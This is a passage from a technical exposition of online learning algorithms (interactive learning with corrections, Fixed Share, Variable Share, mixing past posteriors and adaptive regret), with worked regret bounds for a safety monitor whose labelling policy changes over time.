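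Many policies depend on combinations of features rather than a plain list, such as a rule that prohibits weapon designs except in fiction. Adding such combinations to the candidates increases mistakes only slightly. Including every pair of the 1,000 features raises $n$ to 500,500 but $\log_2 n$ only from 10 to 19. However, the computation grows about 500-fold, and someone has to decide in advance which combinations to include. If no candidate feature can express a prohibition, the resulting errors continue indefinitely and count toward $A$.

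### Corrections to the rule itself

In the examples so far, a label shows that a request is unsafe but not which feature makes it unsafe. *Interactive Learning of a Dynamic Structure* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and colleagues, 2020) studies more informative feedback. In each round, the learner proposes a complete rule, then learns either that the rule is right or one specific way it is wrong.

The candidate rules are the nodes of a graph that the learner knows. The learner proposes a rule, and if it is wrong, the feedback is the first step on a shortest path from the proposal to the true rule. When there are several shortest paths, an adversary may choose among them. For a policy list, two lists are neighbours if they differ in one item, and a correction names one item that is missing or shouldn't be there.

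The feedback in each round can also be wrong, independently of the other rounds, with probability $p < 1/2$. When it is wrong, an adversary chooses what the learner sees. The learner makes a mistake in every round in which its proposal is not exactly the true rule. This standard is stricter than counting a monitor's errors, since a list with one wrong item counts as a mistake even if it would label nearly every request correctly.

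A second graph describes how the rule can change. In what they call the *drifting target* model, the true rule can move only along the edges of this graph, at most $k$ times in $T$ rounds. Let $D$ be the largest number of places the rule could be in the next round, including where it is now. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues give a deterministic algorithm whose expected number of mistakes is at most

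$$\frac{\log_2 N + k \log_2 D + T\,H(k/T)}{1 - H(p)},$$

where $H(x) = x \log_2 \frac{1}{x} + (1-x)\log_2\frac{1}{1-x}$ is the entropy of a biased coin flip. Each change costs $\log_2 D$ instead of $\log_2 N$. The last term in the numerator is the cost of not knowing when the changes happen, and the denominator is the cost of false feedback.

For single-item edits to a list drawn from 1,000 features, $D = 1{,}001$. If the monitor starts with the correct list, the $\log_2 N$ term drops out, and five edits add about 50 mistakes to the bound. If each change could lead to any list of 20 items, five changes would add 690. In either case, not knowing when the changes occur adds another 62 over 10,000 rounds. If the feedback is wrong a tenth of the time, the bound for five single-item edits rises from 112 to 211.

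The algorithm gives a weight to every possible sequence of rules over the $T$ rounds. It sets the starting weights as if the true rule moved at random, staying put in each round with probability $1 - k/T$ and otherwise moving along a random edge. The negative logarithm of the true sequence's starting weight is then at most the numerator of the bound.

In each round, the algorithm adds up the weights of the sequences that pass through each node and proposes the weighted median, the node with the smallest average distance to the others. If the nodes are lists, the median includes an item when lists with more than half of the weight contain it. A correction to this proposal contradicts sequences with at least half of the weight, as a mistake does in the halving algorithm. The algorithm then multiplies the weights of sequences that agree with the feedback by $1-p$ and the other weights by $p$,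 so one false correction doesn't eliminate the true sequence.

The same paper treats a criterion that keeps returning to a few earlier versions, which it calls a *shifting target*. This could happen if two teams of labellers, one strict and one lenient, worked alternate shifts. If the true rule is always one of $s$ unknown rules, the numerator becomes $s\log_2 N + (k+1)\log_2 s + T\,H(k/T)$. With 1,024 candidate rules, two teams and 20 changes of shift, the first two terms add up to 41. The corresponding figure for a learner that started over at each change would be 210. Once both standards are known, each change adds one bit plus its share of the timing term, $T\,H(k/T)$.

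Neither algorithm is practical for long lists as it stands. The algorithm for drifting targets runs in time polynomial in the number of nodes, but 1,000 features give $2^{1000}$ lists. The one for shifting targets takes time that grows as $N^s$.

### Following the corrections

Gao, Maranzatto and Reyzin (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Dynamic Interactive Learning*, analyse a much simpler strategy, in which the learner adopts each correction and proposes the result in the next round. This works well for a policy list with truthful feedback, because each mistake prompts a correction that removes one difference between the proposal and the true list, and each edit to the true list adds at most one. A monitor that starts with an empty list therefore makes at most 20 mistakes on the original items and one for each of the five edits, or 25 in total.

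In the earlier setting, where the monitor received only labels on whole requests, an adversary could force 45 mistakes with five additions alone. The difference comes entirely from the feedback. If reviewers name the violated clause instead of only marking the request unsafe, a new prohibition can cause one mistake rather than nine.

The simple strategy has no memory, so it also adopts false corrections. Gao and colleagues prove a bound for general graphs that includes a term $pT/(1-p)$, which is about 101 mistakes for 10,000 rounds with 1 per cent false feedback. Unlike the number of mistakes caused by the edits, this term grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The median algorithm avoids this growth because it weighs each correction against all the earlier ones.

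### Does unknown timing have to cost so much?

Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues also prove that on some graphs, given enough rounds, every algorithm, even a randomised one, makes at least $(\log_2 N + k\log_2 D)/(1-H(p))$ mistakes, up to lower-order terms. The $\log_2 D$ term for each change is therefore unavoidable in general. This lower bound doesn't include the timing term $T\,H(k/T)$, but they conjectured that the upper bound was tight.

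Gao and colleagues claim to have closed the gap with a lower bound that includes the timing term. As stated, their result can't hold when feedback is always truthful, because the restart argument works in this setting too. The learner proposes the median of the rules that agree with all feedback since the last restart, and restarts when none is left. With 1,024 rules and five changes, the learner makes at most 65 mistakes, however long the run is. The timing term alone is about 95 for a million rounds and keeps growing with $T$.

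The proof's likely flaw is that it relies on a lower bound for noisy binary search, which counts every query, while the drifting problem counts only mistakes. A round in which the learner's proposal is right adds no mistake but still shows that the rule hasn't moved. When feedback can be false, the learner has to distinguish a real change from a false correction, and if it repeats its old proposal to find out, it makes a mistake whenever the rule has moved. The number of mistakes caused by not knowing when the rule changed could plausibly grow with $T$ in that case, but this proof does not establish that.

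## Fixed Share: keeping up with a changing best expert

Giving every expert a minimum weight lets a monitor recover from an unannounced change, but the bound in the earlier example allowed about 2.6 mistakes for every mistake of the best expert. Exponential weights avoids this multiplier, but its guarantee covers only a fixed comparator. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) combines the two advantages by adding one step to exponential weights.

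### How exponential weights gets stuck

In the example of rules A and B, the weighted majority algorithm without a floor followed A until A had made 500 errors, which took all 5,000 rounds after the change. Exponential weights is just as slow at any learning rate, because its weights depend only on total losses, and B's total stays above A's until the end.

With the running example's learning rate of 0.061 and negligible weight on the other 98 experts, the monitor is expected to make about 12 mistakes before the change and 489 after it. Despite these later mistakes, its static regret is close to zero, because the best single expert also makes 500 mistakes.

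Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, observed the same failure on artificial data. There were 20,000 experts and 1,400 rounds, and the good expert changed every 200 rounds. The good expert had an average squared error of 0.0075 per round, compared with 0.083 for the others. Exponential weights learned the first good expert but stayed with it in later segments where another expert was better, losing as much per round there as a typical bad expert.

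To measure this failure, we need a comparator that can switch. *Tracking regret* is the learner's loss minus the loss of the best sequence of experts with at most $k$ switches:

$$R_T(k) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(p_t, y_t) \; - \; \min_{\substack{i_1,\dots,i_T \\ \text{at most } k \text{ switches}}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f_{i_t,t}, y_t).$$

With $k = 0$, tracking regret is static regret. With $k = 1$, the comparator can follow A and then B without a mistake, and exponential weights has a tracking regret of about 500.

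### The share step

Fixed Share has two parameters, the learning rate $\eta$ and a *switching rate* $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

```
set w[i] = 1/N for every expert i
for each round:
    predict with the experts' predictions, weighted by w
    receive the correct label
    for every i:  v[i] = w[i] * exp(-η * loss of expert i)       (loss update)
    divide every v[i] by the sum of all v
    for every i:  w[i] = (1-α) * v[i] + α * (1 - v[i]) / (N-1)   (share update)
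```

The loss update is ordinary exponential weights. The share update takes a fraction $\alpha$ of each expert's weight and divides it equally among the other experts. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives exponential weights. The algorithm stores one weight per expert and updates each weight in constant time per round.

Sharing keeps every weight at or above $\alpha/(N-1)$. With 100 experts and $\alpha = 0.0004$, that is only about four millionths of the total, but it is enough because an expert's relative weight grows exponentially once its rivals start making errors. With $\eta = 0.216$, B overtakes A after at most 58 of A's errors instead of 500. At one error per ten requests, this takes about 580 requests instead of 5,000. (These values of $\alpha$ and $\eta$ suit four switches in 10,000 rounds, as the bound below shows.)

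Imposing a minimum weight directly works about as well as Fixed Share. In *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) analysed both methods and found essentially the same bounds for each, including for comparators that are mixtures of experts and for regret on single intervals.

### One expert for every sequence

Fixed Share is exactly exponential weights applied to a larger set of experts, in which every possible sequence of the original experts counts as one expert. One such sequence is "follow A for 5,000 rounds, then B." With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, there are $100^{10{,}000} = 10^{20{,}000}$ sequences.

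If all these sequences started with equal weight, the bound would be useless. The cost of finding the best sequence would be $\ln N^T = T \ln N$, and the regret bound would exceed the number of rounds. So sequences with few switches need to start with more weight. Fixed Share corresponds to giving a sequence with $k$ switches the starting weight

$$\pi = \frac{1}{N} \left(\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\right)^{k} (1-\alpha)^{T-1-k}.$$

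This is the probability of the sequence under random movement, as with the starting weights for drifting rules in the previous section. In each round, the sequence stays with the same expert with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise switches to one of the other experts, each equally likely.

To predict the next label, the monitor needs only the total weight of the sequences that use expert $i$ in the next round. Call this total $W_{t+1}(i)$. All the sequences that use expert $j$ in round $t$ have the same loss in that round, and all of them move from $j$ to $i$ with the same probability, whatever they did earlier. The monitor can therefore treat them as a single group:

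$$W_{t+1}(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_t(j)\, e^{-\eta \ell_{j,t}}\, P(j \to i).$$

Here $\ell_{j,t}$ is the loss of expert $j$, and $P(j \to i)$ is $1-\alpha$ if $i = j$ and $\alpha/(N-1)$ otherwise. The exponential factor is the loss update, and the sum over $j$ is the share update. The algorithm therefore tracks 100 weights instead of $10^{20{,}000}$. *Lecture 10* (Gopalan and Barman, 2015) gives a full proof by induction for a close variant that divides the shared weight among all $N$ experts, including the one it came from.

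Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, describe Fixed Share as a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unobserved state (here, the identity of the best expert) changes from round to round. They use the starting weights to build a predictor and caution against reading the weights as beliefs about a true sequence of experts. This matters for a safety criterion because policy teams don't revise rules at random. The guarantee holds for any sequence of revisions but is weaker for sequences with a low starting weight.

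### What names and dates cost

The bound is easiest to derive for *log loss*, which scores predicted probabilities. An expert that gives probability $q$ to the correct label has loss $-\ln q$, which is about 0.1 when $q = 0.9$ and 4.6 when $q = 0.01$.

Let the monitor predict with the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, and set $\eta = 1$. The factor $e^{-\eta \ell}$ in the loss update is then simply $q$. Multiplying together the probabilities that the monitor gave to the correct labels in all $T$ rounds yields

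$$\sum_{s} \pi(s) \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_{s_t,t},$$

where the sum runs over all sequences $s$, and $q_{s_t,t}$ is the probability that the expert used by $s$ in round $t$ gave to the correct label. No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the best sequence. Taking negative logarithms, we find that the monitor's loss is at most the loss of that sequence plus $-\ln \pi$. Written out, the regret is at most

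$$C = \ln N + k \ln (N-1) - k \ln \alpha - (T-1-k) \ln (1-\alpha).$$

Each term is part of the length of a description of the best sequence of experts, written for someone who knows only the pool. Naming the first of the $N$ experts adds $\ln N$ to the length. Each switch then requires naming a successor from the $N-1$ remaining experts. The two terms with $\alpha$ account for when the switches happen. Every switch adds $-\ln \alpha$, and every round without a switch adds a small amount, $-\ln(1-\alpha)$.

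The dates add least to $C$ when $\alpha$ equals the actual rate of switching, $k/(T-1)$. They then add about $k \ln(T/k) + k$, which is the same timing term as in the bounds for drifting rules, in natural logarithms instead of bits. With $N = 100$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $k = 4$, the names add 23.0 and the dates 35.3, so $C = 58.3$. Learning when the rule changed therefore adds more to the bound than learning what it changed to. Increasing $T$ to a million raises the dates' contribution to 53.7 and leaves the names' contribution unchanged.

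### From log loss to wrong labels

Because the sequences are themselves experts, the earlier proof for losses between 0 and 1 also applies, with $C$ in place of $\ln N$:

$$R_T(k) \le \frac{C}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R_T(k) \le \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\, C} \quad \text{for } \eta = \sqrt{8C/T}.$$

In the example, the bound is $\sqrt{5{,}000 \times 58.3} \approx 540$, with a learning rate of 0.216. One error now cuts an expert's weight by about 19 per cent, compared with 6 per cent when the comparator was fixed. With the old rate of 0.061, the bound would be 1,036.

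If the operator knew the dates of the four switches, the monitor could restart exponential weights at each one. The worst case for this method is five equal segments, which gives a bound of $5\sqrt{1{,}000 \ln 100} \approx 339$. Dropping the part of $C$ that accounts for the dates also gives 339. The difference of about 200 mistakes therefore comes entirely from not knowing when the rule changes. The table shows how this difference grows for 100 experts and 10,000 rounds.

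| Switches | Known dates, with restarts | Unknown dates, with Fixed Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 | 152 |
| 1 | 215 | 312 |
| 4 | 339 | 540 |
| 20 | 695 | 1,097 |
| 100 | 1,525 | 2,263 |

In the case of rules A and B, the row for one switch guarantees at most 312 expected mistakes. Exponential weights makes about 500.

A bound of 540 extra mistakes in 10,000 requests is still poor for a safety monitor, but four changes in that many requests is very fast. The earlier example of a monitor for OpenAI's Model Spec had four revisions in 4.12 million rounds. With 100 experts and one switch per revision, Fixed Share's bound is about 13,000 more mistakes than the best sequence of experts makes, or about three per thousand replies. Knowing the revision dates would reduce the bound to about 6,900.

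The bound grows with $\sqrt{T}$ because of the term $\eta T/8$, which disappears for mixable losses. A loss is *mixable* if, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, the learner can always combine the experts' predictions so that its loss in a round is at most $-\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln \sum_i w_i e^{-\gamma \ell_i}$. Log loss and squared error are mixable. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives the regret of Fixed Share as order $\sqrt{Tk\log(NT)}$ for bounded losses and order $k \log(NT)$ for mixable ones.

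With a suitable way of combining predictions, the bound for squared error is half that for log loss, or 29 in the example. This bound doesn't apply to the number of wrong labels. A monitor that flags requests with more than a 50 per cent predicted chance of being unsafe will let through an unsafe request it puts at 49 per cent, even though its squared error on that request is only 0.26.

### Variable Share and nearly perfect experts

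Fixed Share redistributes part of each expert's weight in every round, even if the expert has never been wrong. This is wasteful over a long quiet period, since there is no reason to move weight away from an expert that makes no errors. Herbster and Warmuth's second algorithm, *Variable Share*, makes the amount depend on the expert's loss. An expert with loss $\ell$ in a round loses a fraction $1-(1-\alpha)^{\ell}$ of its weight, which is $\alpha$ after an outright error and zero after a perfect prediction.

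When the loss in each round is at most 1, their bound on the regret is of order

$$k \log N + k \log \frac{L}{k},$$

where $L$ is the total loss of the best sequence with $k$ switches. The constant depends on the loss function. The number of rounds has dropped out entirely.

To see why, suppose that B replaces A in round 5,001, but A makes no error until round 5,030. A sequence that waits for this error before switching makes only one more error than a sequence that switches in round 5,001, so we need only consider sequences that switch just after an error. If the best sequence makes few errors, there are few such rounds to choose from, and specifying $k$ of them adds about $k \ln(L/k)$ to the bound instead of $k \ln(T/k)$. With four switches and $L = 20$, this term falls from 31 to 6. Over a million rounds, it would fall from 50 to 6.

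The saving depends on label quality, because a wrong label counts as an error even for an expert that follows the policy perfectly. If labellers get 3 per cent of 10,000 requests wrong, $L$ is about 300 and the term for the dates of the shifts is 17. The operator also has to estimate more in advance. *Anomaly detection with superexperts under delayed feedback* (2020) derives a bound of this order with $\alpha = k/(2k+L)$, where $k$ and $L$ are guessed before the run. For $k = 4$ and $L = 20$ this gives $\alpha = 0.14$, hundreds of times the value for Fixed Share. Variable Share can use such a high rate because most experts that are doing well share none of their weight.

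Log loss doesn't fit this scheme well. Even a good expert has some loss in nearly every round unless it is completely certain, and a confidently wrong expert's loss has no upper limit.

Fixed Share has a tighter bound on expected mistakes when the best sequence makes few. Substituting $C$ for $\ln N$ in the earlier small-loss bound gives $\sqrt{2LC} + C$. With $L = 20$, this reduces the bound on the monitor's expected mistakes beyond those of the best sequence from 540 to 107. The operator has to choose $\eta$ to suit $L$ to get this bound.

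### Nobody knows the switching rate

The main practical objection to Fixed Share is that the best $\alpha$ depends on $k$, and an operator who doesn't know when the policy will change is unlikely to know how often it will change.

A moderate error in $\alpha$ raises the bound only a little. If the operator sets $\alpha$ to $r$ times the best value, $C$ rises by about $k(r - 1 - \ln r)$ as long as $\alpha$ is small. With four switches, an $\alpha$ ten times too low adds 5.6 to $C$, and one ten times too high adds 27. If $\eta$ is adjusted to match, the bound on wrong labels rises from 540 to 565 in the first case and 652 in the second. When in doubt, it is therefore better to guess too low than too high, but not zero, because that would give exponential weights.

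Koolen and de Rooij (2013) point out in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* that the penalty for a wrong fixed rate grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the error becomes serious in a long run. Suppose the operator sets $\alpha = 0.01$ and the rule changes four times in a million rounds. The rounds without a switch then add about 10,000 to $C$, whereas with the right rate the dates of the changes would add only 54.

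One solution is to let the switching rate fall over time. For example, the probability of a switch after round $t$ could be $1/(t+1)$. The rounds without a switch then add at most $\ln T$ to the regret bound in total, and a switch after round $t$ adds $\ln t$ plus the term for identifying the new expert. For four evenly spaced switches in 10,000 rounds, specifying when the switches happen adds 43 instead of 35, but the operator doesn't need to know $k$ or $T$. Koolen and de Rooij propose a rate that falls faster, so that the regret does not keep growing with $T$ if the number of switches is limited. With either rate, late switches add more to the bound than early ones, so this approach suits a policy that settles down over time better than one that developers will keep revising.

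The monitor can also learn the switching rate $\alpha$ from the data. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* puts a prior on $\alpha$ and averages over it. In effect, a sequence of experts that has switched $s$ times in its first $t$ rounds switches next with probability $(s + \frac{1}{2})/t$. For log loss, this adds at most $\ln 2 + \frac{1}{2}\ln(T-1)$ to the bound for the best fixed $\alpha$, or 5.3 for 10,000 rounds. However, the monitor has to keep a separate weight for every combination of an expert and a number of switches so far. With 100 experts, that is a million weights by round 10,000.

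Running several copies of Fixed Share with different rates and combining them with exponential weights takes less computation. For 10,000 rounds, 14 copies cover the rates from $1/(T-1)$ upwards, with each rate double the last. Under log loss, choosing among the copies adds at most $\ln 14 \approx 2.6$ to the loss, and the gaps between the rates add at most about $0.07k$. With four switches the total is at most about 2.9, which is less than Bousquet's method adds, and the monitor stores only 1,400 expert weights. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) uses such a grid to decide when an investor should follow a prediction, reverse it or play safe, on the grounds that nobody can know the right switching rate in advance.

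None of these methods sets the learning rate, which also depends on $k$ when the loss is the number of wrong labels. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (Lu and Zhang, 2019) mentions Luo and Schapire's AdaNormalHedge, which has no parameters to set. Its tracking bound is still tighter when the best sequence has a small loss.

Lu and Zhang's own two algorithms have bounds that depend on other features of the data. One bound replaces $T$ in the usual $\sqrt{kT\log(NT/k)}$ with the sum of the squared losses of the best sequence. This helps when losses are fractions. If the best sequence loses 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds, its losses add up to 100 but their squares add up to 10. Squaring makes no difference when every loss is 0 or 1.

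The other algorithm's bound depends on how much the experts' losses change from one round to the next. Lu and Zhang square the largest change in any expert's loss in each round and add up the squares. They call this total a path length, but it measures changes in the losses, not movement of the comparator. With right-or-wrong losses and 100 experts, at least one expert will probably switch between right and wrong in almost every round, so the total is close to $T$ and the bound is no better than before. Both algorithms also take the number of segments as an input, so the user still has to guess it.

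### Using what the operator does know

A fixed $\alpha$ does not adjust when a change is announced. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) lets both the switching rate and how the algorithm distributes the shared weight vary from round to round. Fixed Share is the special case in which both stay constant. The paper uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to control both, but an operator could set them by hand.

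Suppose the developer announces four revisions, and the operator sets the switching rate to $\frac{1}{2}$ on those dates and to zero otherwise. The dates then add $4 \ln 2 \approx 2.8$ to the bound instead of 35.3. A rate of $\frac{1}{2}$ also allows for a revision that doesn't change the best expert, and that date adds the same amount. But a rate of zero between announcements does not protect the monitor against unannounced changes, such as a shift in labelling habits. A small positive rate restores this protection and increases the bound modestly.

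The distribution of the shared weight can also reflect how similar the experts are. If they are thresholds on a risk score, the new best threshold is more likely to be near the old one than far from it. Koolen and de Rooij's 2013 paper includes a model for ordered experts and another for switches that come in clusters, as might happen when a major revision leads to a series of corrections.

So far, the pool of experts has been fixed. But a developer may train a new classifier only after writing a new rule. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) extends tracking to pools that grow over time.

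If one of the experts is a classifier that updates itself on every label, then after a change of rule its training data will mostly follow the old rule. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, ask whether such an expert should learn from all the data or only from its own segment. On artificial data with ten segments, experts that learned from all the data did far worse, because they were also fitted to data from other segments.

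The obvious remedy is to start a fresh copy of each expert in every round, in case a new segment begins there. The number of copies grows with the number of rounds $T$, so the total running time grows with $T^2$. Koolen and van Erven estimate that such an algorithm effectively stops after about 100,000 rounds. They show how to avoid most or all of this slowdown for experts that are hidden Markov models, but not for learning experts in general.

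### When an old rule comes back

Developers sometimes replace A with B and later roll back the change. Fixed Share treats the return to A like a switch to an expert it has never followed, because A's weight has fallen close to that of every other discarded expert. Identifying A again adds another $\ln(N-1)$ to the bound.

Suppose the best sequence has $k$ switches but uses only $m$ different experts, with $m$ much smaller than $k$. The computer scientist Yoav Freund asked whether an algorithm could take advantage of this. As with the shifting target in the previous section, one could name the pool of $m$ experts once, using $\ln \binom{N}{m}$ nats, and then name one of its members for each segment, using $\ln m$ nats each time. Specifying when the switches occur would take as many nats as before.

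Freund suggested running a copy of Fixed Share on every possible pool and combining the copies. This achieves the bound above but is impractically slow, because 20,000 experts form about $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ pools of three.

Bousquet and Warmuth found a practical alternative, *mixing past posteriors*. The posteriors are the weights $v_t$ that the algorithm has after the loss update in round $t$. In addition to the current weights, the algorithm keeps a record of the earlier ones, and it sets the weights for the next round to

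$$w_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\, v_t + \alpha \sum_{q=0}^{t-1} \gamma_q v_q,$$

where the coefficients $\gamma_q$ add up to 1 and $v_0$ gives every expert the same weight. Putting the entire coefficient on $v_0$ gives essentially Fixed Share. Bousquet and Warmuth instead spread it over all earlier rounds, either equally or in proportion to $1/(t-q)$, which favours recent rounds.

Suppose the criterion is A for the first 5,000 rounds and B for the next 4,000, and then the developer restores A. A held most of the weight in more than half of the earlier rounds, so with equal coefficients it keeps at least about $\alpha/2$ of the total while B is in force. Fixed Share guarantees only $\alpha/99$. With the values of $\alpha$ and $\eta$ used above, A overtakes B after at most about 40 of B's errors, compared with 58 under Fixed Share.

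The proof uses the fact that $w_{t+1}$ gives each expert at least $\alpha\gamma_q$ times its weight in any earlier round $q$. When the best sequence returns to A, the analysis can therefore resume from the weight that A had when it was last the best expert. Only the first appearance of each expert costs $\ln N$. For log loss and $\alpha = k/(T-1)$, the scheme that favours recent rounds has a regret of at most about

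$$m \ln N + \left(k \ln\frac{T}{k} + k\right) + k \ln \frac{T(m-1)}{k} + k \ln\ln(eT).$$

The first term is the regret from identifying the pool of experts, which is incurred only once, and the bracket is the usual regret from locating the switches. The third term covers the choice of an expert from the pool. It also repeats $k \ln (T/k)$, because returning to an expert means drawing on the weights from a particular earlier round, and the bound includes the regret from locating that round.

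The bound for mixing past posteriors grows more slowly with the number of experts than the bound for Fixed Share, but it counts the times of the switches twice, which can cancel the saving. In the previous section's example of two teams of labellers, with 20 changes of shift in 10,000 rounds and 1,024 experts, the bound is 329 for mixing past posteriors and 290 for Fixed Share. With a million experts, the bounds are 343 and 434. Mixing past posteriors has the lower bound in this example only if there are more than about 8,000 experts. For a single rollback and a pool of 100 experts, Fixed Share has the better guarantee. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) proves a tighter upper bound on regret than earlier analyses of this problem, and cites work in which algorithms with memory performed well in practice, including in intrusion detection.

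Memory also helped more in Bousquet and Warmuth's experiments than in their bounds. In the test with 20,000 experts, three good experts took turns over seven segments. Fixed Share recovered after every switch, with about the same extra loss each time. Mixing past posteriors had a smaller extra loss whenever an earlier expert returned, although its basic bound for this case is about 9 per cent higher than Fixed Share's. In another test, ten experts took turns in three cycles. Memory was a slight disadvantage in the first cycle, when every expert was new, but an advantage in the later ones, even though each expert had been out of use for 1,800 rounds before it returned.

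The difference was largest when an expert returned to being the best only briefly. One expert was the best for 200 rounds at a time and another for only 50. The short segments ended before Fixed Share could put enough weight on the second expert, and it did worse than plain exponential weights, which effectively treated those segments as noise. With memory, the second expert's weight started higher each time, and after five short segments the algorithm could recover before each one ended. All of these tests used artificial data and parameters tuned optimally using $k$ and $m$, which the operator of a real monitor would not know.

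Favouring recent rounds requires storing all past weights, or an approximation that keeps about $N \log t$ numbers. Giving all past rounds equal coefficients requires storing only the current weights and the average of the past ones, which is $2N$ numbers. Bousquet and Warmuth found that this version performed essentially as well in their experiments, despite its weaker bound.

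## Adaptive regret: guarantees on every stretch of time

A monitor can have a good record for the year and still fail for a whole week. Suppose it handles 10,000 replies a day and mislabels 1 per cent of them in ordinary weeks, but 20 per cent in the week after a policy revision. Its error rate for the year is about 1.4 per cent, and an operator who looks only at that figure won't notice that 14,000 of the errors happened in seven days.

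A tracking bound doesn't rule this out, because it limits only the total number of extra mistakes. In the earlier example of four revisions in 4.12 million rounds, Fixed Share's bound was about 13,000 more mistakes than the best sequence of experts. The bound would still hold if all 13,000 fell in one week, and the monitor would then mislabel an extra 19 per cent of that week's replies.

### Regret on every interval

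Hazan and Seshadhri (2009), in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, define *adaptive regret* as the largest regret on any contiguous interval, measured against the best fixed comparator for that interval:

$$\max_{1 \le r \le s \le T} \left( \sum_{t=r}^{s} \ell(p_t, y_t) \; - \; \min_{i} \sum_{t=r}^{s} \ell(f_{i,t}, y_t) \right).$$

The interval from $r$ to $s$ can be the week after a revision or the whole year, and each interval can have a different best expert. The definition does not include the number of switches, $k$.

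Tracking regret is a total over all $T$ rounds, so a good period can offset a bad one. Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 fewer mistakes than the comparator in March and 1,000 more in April. It can beat the comparator in March if, for instance, the rule changed more than $k$ times that month. Its tracking regret for the two months is zero, but if the comparator followed one expert throughout April, its adaptive regret is at least 1,000. Hazan and Seshadhri note that low adaptive regret implies low tracking regret, but the converse need not hold.

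Low static regret doesn't imply low adaptive regret either. In the earlier example of rules A and B, exponential weights has static regret close to zero but adaptive regret of at least about 489, the number of mistakes it makes after the change. Hazan and Seshadhri give a similar example for squared error, where a method with static regret of order $\log T$ has adaptive regret of order $T$.

### Follow the Leading History

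Hazan and Seshadhri's algorithm, *Follow the Leading History*, takes any method with low static regret and starts a new copy of it in every round. Each copy learns only from the rounds after its own start. If the criterion changes in round 5,001, the copy that starts in that round never sees a label from the old rule. The monitor doesn't know which copy this is, so it treats the copies as experts and gives more weight to those that predict well. Round $t$ goes as follows:

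1. Start a new copy with weight $1/t$, and multiply the other weights by $1 - 1/t$ so that the total stays at 1.
2. Predict with the weighted average of the copies' predictions.
3. Multiply the weight of each copy by $e^{-c\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss and $c$ is a constant that depends on the loss function.
4. Delete the copies that have reached the end of their lifetime, and rescale the remaining weights.

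The deletions prevent the slowdown that Koolen and van Erven described for fresh copies of every expert. If $2^j$ is the largest power of two that divides a copy's starting round, the copy lasts for another $2^{j+2}+1$ rounds. A copy that starts in an odd round lasts for 5 more rounds, while one that starts in round 1,024 lasts for 4,097. Only 28 copies are alive in round 10,000, and in general the number is of order $\log T$.

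The schedule ensures that, for any interval ending now, some active copy started in the first half of it. That copy covers the interval from its own start to the end, so the uncovered part is at most half as long as the interval. The same argument then applies to the uncovered part, using a copy that was active when that part ended. Repeating this covers the entire interval in at most about $\log_2 T$ steps, which is enough for a guarantee on the whole interval.

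The regret in each step is of order $\log T$ if the loss is *exp-concave*, which means that $e^{-c\ell}$ is a concave function of the prediction for some $c > 0$. Log loss and squared error are exp-concave. The adaptive regret is then of order $\log^2 T$. Keeping every copy running reduces the adaptive regret to order $\log T$ but makes the algorithm slow again.

Hazan and Seshadhri tested the method on share trading, using 1,000 days of prices for 50 stocks. The adaptive version's annual yield was one to two percentage points higher than the base algorithm's. This suggests restarts can help on real data, but a result on share prices is weak evidence of how restarts would perform on safety labels.

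### Why a bound in T misses short intervals

The probability of a wrong label, $|p_t - y_t|$, is convex but not exp-concave, and the guarantee for such losses is much weaker. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) gives the adaptive regret of the efficient version as order $\sqrt{T \log^3 T}$, which is about 121,000 for 4.12 million rounds, ignoring constants. The loss in a round is at most 1, so regret on an interval cannot exceed the number of rounds in it. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for any period shorter than 12 days, including the week after a revision.

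A better algorithm could lower this figure only so far, because the whole run is itself an interval. Adaptive regret is therefore at least as large as static regret, which an adversary can push to about $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. With 100 experts and 4.12 million rounds, that is about 3,080. Even the best possible bound of this kind would not rule out the monitor mislabeling all of the first 3,080 replies after a revision, which is more than seven hours of traffic. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) points out that adaptive regret is uninformative for intervals of order $\sqrt{T}$ or shorter. This is because adaptive regret is a maximum over intervals of all lengths, so a single number has to cover both the longest interval and the shortest.

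### Geometric intervals

*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) proposed a separate bound for each interval length. For each length $\tau$, the *strongly adaptive regret* is the largest regret on any interval of exactly $\tau$ rounds. An algorithm is *strongly adaptive* if, for every $\tau$, this regret is at most a power of $\log T$ times the best regret that any algorithm could guarantee if it faced only those $\tau$ rounds.

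Their method also runs many copies of a base algorithm, but it fixes the start and end of each copy in advance. The copies run on *geometric intervals*, which have the form

$$[\, i \cdot 2^j, \; (i+1) \cdot 2^j - 1 \,], \qquad i = 1, 2, \dots, \quad j = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

The intervals have lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and those of each length follow one another without gaps. Round $t$ lies in $\lfloor \log_2 t \rfloor + 1$ of them, so 14 copies are active in round 10,000 and 22 in round 4.12 million.

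Most stretches of time are not geometric intervals, but a few geometric intervals can always be joined to make one. Daniely and colleagues give the example of rounds 1 to 30, which split into

$$[1],\ [2,3],\ [4,7],\ [8,15],\ [16,23],\ [24,27],\ [28,29],\ [30].$$

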